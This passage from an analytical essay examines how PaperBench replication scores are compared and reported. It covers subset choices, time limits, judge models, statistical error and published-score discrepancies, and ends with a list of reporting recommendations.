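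At 15 minutes a leaf, this audit could take 75 hours, and each agent in a comparison would need a separate audit. The audit also treats human grades as correct. Having two people grade some of the same leaves would at least show how often they disagree.

### Comparisons that mislead

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system for turning papers into code outscores PaperBench's human experts. On the three papers that the experts worked on for 48 hours, the system averaged 75.9% ± 4.5, against 72.4% for the best human attempts. Both figures cover code leaves only. However, the experts were attempting the full benchmark, so they also spent time running experiments and checking results, while DeepCode's score came from Code-Dev.

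The lead of 3.5 points is also smaller than the error in DeepCode's own score, and that error doesn't account for the choice of papers. The comparison puts DeepCode at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets the average of three runs against the best of three human attempts. The result supports the claim that the judge accepted about as much of DeepCode's code as of the experts', but it doesn't show which of them would reproduce more of a paper.

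Li and colleagues also contrast a "paper replication score" of 42% for earlier agents with 72% for human experts. The 42% is o1's average on the code leaves of all 20 papers after 36 hours, and the 72% is the experts' average on the code leaves of three papers. On the full benchmark, the corresponding scores are 26.0% and 41.4%. Code-Dev scores predict full scores only weakly, so a score reported without the benchmark version can seriously mislead readers.

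Subsets can be easier or harder than the full set. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites PaperBench scores of 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts, but doesn't mention that both come from three of the benchmark's 20 papers. Those three seem to be harder than average for agents. o1 averaged 6.9% on them and 13.2% on all 20 in the main experiment, and 20.0% and 24.4% in the 12-hour set-up. Comparing the experts' 41% with an agent's average over all 20 papers therefore makes the agent look closer to the experts than it is.

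Li and colleagues compared their system, DeepCode, with commercial coding agents on five papers that were easier for DeepCode than the full set of 20. DeepCode scored 84.8% on those five and 73.5% on all 20. Claude Code scored 58.7% on the same five, so comparing the two systems is fair, although five papers is a small sample. It would be unfair to compare DeepCode's 84.8% with another system's score on all 20.

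OpenAI has used a different subset in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models. In late 2025, it tested GPT-5.2 without web browsing on ten PaperBench papers that each need less than 10 GB of external data. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the gap between those models varied from paper to paper as much as the gap between o1 and Claude did, the standard error of the gap on ten papers would be nearly 3 points, so a one-point difference would be weak evidence of which model is better.

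The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, which followed soon after, reports that the new model set "a new upper bound" on the same ten papers. OpenAI raised the model's reasoning effort from "high" to "extra high" for this test, so a comparison between the two cards mixes a change of model with a change of settings. Neither card's text names the judge or splits the score by leaf type.

**Time limits and tools** can differ even when the papers are the same. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a smaller "lite" version of Code-Dev and stops PaperBench's two standard agent set-ups after one hour, because o1 had improved little after that point. The time limit is a sensible way to save money, but an agent that keeps improving after an hour would lose more from it than o1 did.

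Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, includes a version of PaperBench that is still in development. By default it runs 23 papers instead of 20, stops an agent after six hours or 100 messages, and provides somewhat different tools. Its default judge, intended for testing the software, gives every leaf a zero. Anyone quoting a score from this version should say which of these settings they changed.

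**Different judges** can give different scores to two equally good agents. In Starace and colleagues' test, the F1 of five judge models ranged from 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.84 for o1. Suppose two submissions both have a true score of 60%. A judge with a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 15% would give one of them 55%, and a stricter judge with rates of 5% and 25% would give the other 47%. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve, so comparisons over several years are especially prone to this error. Developers who keep old submissions can regrade them with the new judge.

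Using the same judge for every agent can also be unfair. In *PAPERBENCHX*, GPT-5.6-sol grades every agent, including itself and GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. The benchmark's automatic checks of files, units and numbers limit any favouritism, but some leaves depend on the judge's scientific interpretation. A second judge from another company could regrade a sample of those leaves from every agent.

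The top three agents in that benchmark scored 59.1%, 58.2% and 58.0%, based on one outcome per task and published without error estimates. If the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average difference over 93 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, about twice the gap between first and third place. The second and third agents, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, also refused 11 and 13 of the tasks, and the benchmark scored Claude Opus 5's work on those tasks instead. If Opus 5 did as well on Fable 5.1's 11 refused tasks as it did overall, it contributed about 6 of Fable 5.1's 58.2 points. This scoring is defensible because someone using Fable 5.1 with the same fallback would also get Opus 5's help, but the score measures the two models together.

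### What to report

A report on replication scores should contain enough detail for readers to find such problems themselves:

- **The version of the test.** Name the papers, the time limit, the computing power, the tools, and whether the scorer ran the code. Code-Dev scores need that label wherever they appear, including in charts.
- **Scores by leaf type.** Give code, execution and result scores beside the total, and explain how the scorer calculated them.
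- **The full-reproduction rate.** State the threshold and the number of successes. Even zero successes on 20 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.
- **Every run on every paper.** Give the number of runs and report the run error and the paper error separately. For a comparison, give the error of the difference.
- **The reason for each zero.** A crash, a refusal, a disqualification and an empty submission call for different responses. Of PaperBench's ten disqualified runs, six were by Gemini 2.0 Flash.
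- **The judge.** Give the exact model version, its settings and instructions, and its false-pass and false-fail rates on a human-graded sample of the submissions.
- **The effect of other weights.** Show whether the ranking changes under reasonable alternatives.

*PAPERBENCHX* already publishes several of these. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* is a better model for repeated runs because it measures how completion, numerical accuracy, time and the agent's own judgments vary between independent runs on the same papers.

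Publishing every run also lets readers catch mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores on the 20 papers average 19.8%, not the 21.0% given as its overall result in the main experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash's three scores on the FRE paper are 0%, 0% and 0.7%, but their published average is 6.1%. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking of the agents, but the first is larger than Claude's published error of 0.8 points.

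A scorer can test how much the ranking of agents depends on the rubric's weights by replacing each weight with a random value from a range that the paper's author considers reasonable and recalculating the scores. The scorer repeats this a thousand times and reports how often each agent comes first, with no new grading needed. Published scores by leaf type allow a rougher check. In PaperBench's main experiment, Claude beat o1 by 15.9 points on code and 0.7 on results but lost by 3.9 on execution, so it stays ahead as long as code carries at least a fifth of the weight. The order of o1's 12-hour and 36-hour runs is less secure, because the longer runs scored 1.6 points higher on the full benchmark but 0.9 points lower on code alone.
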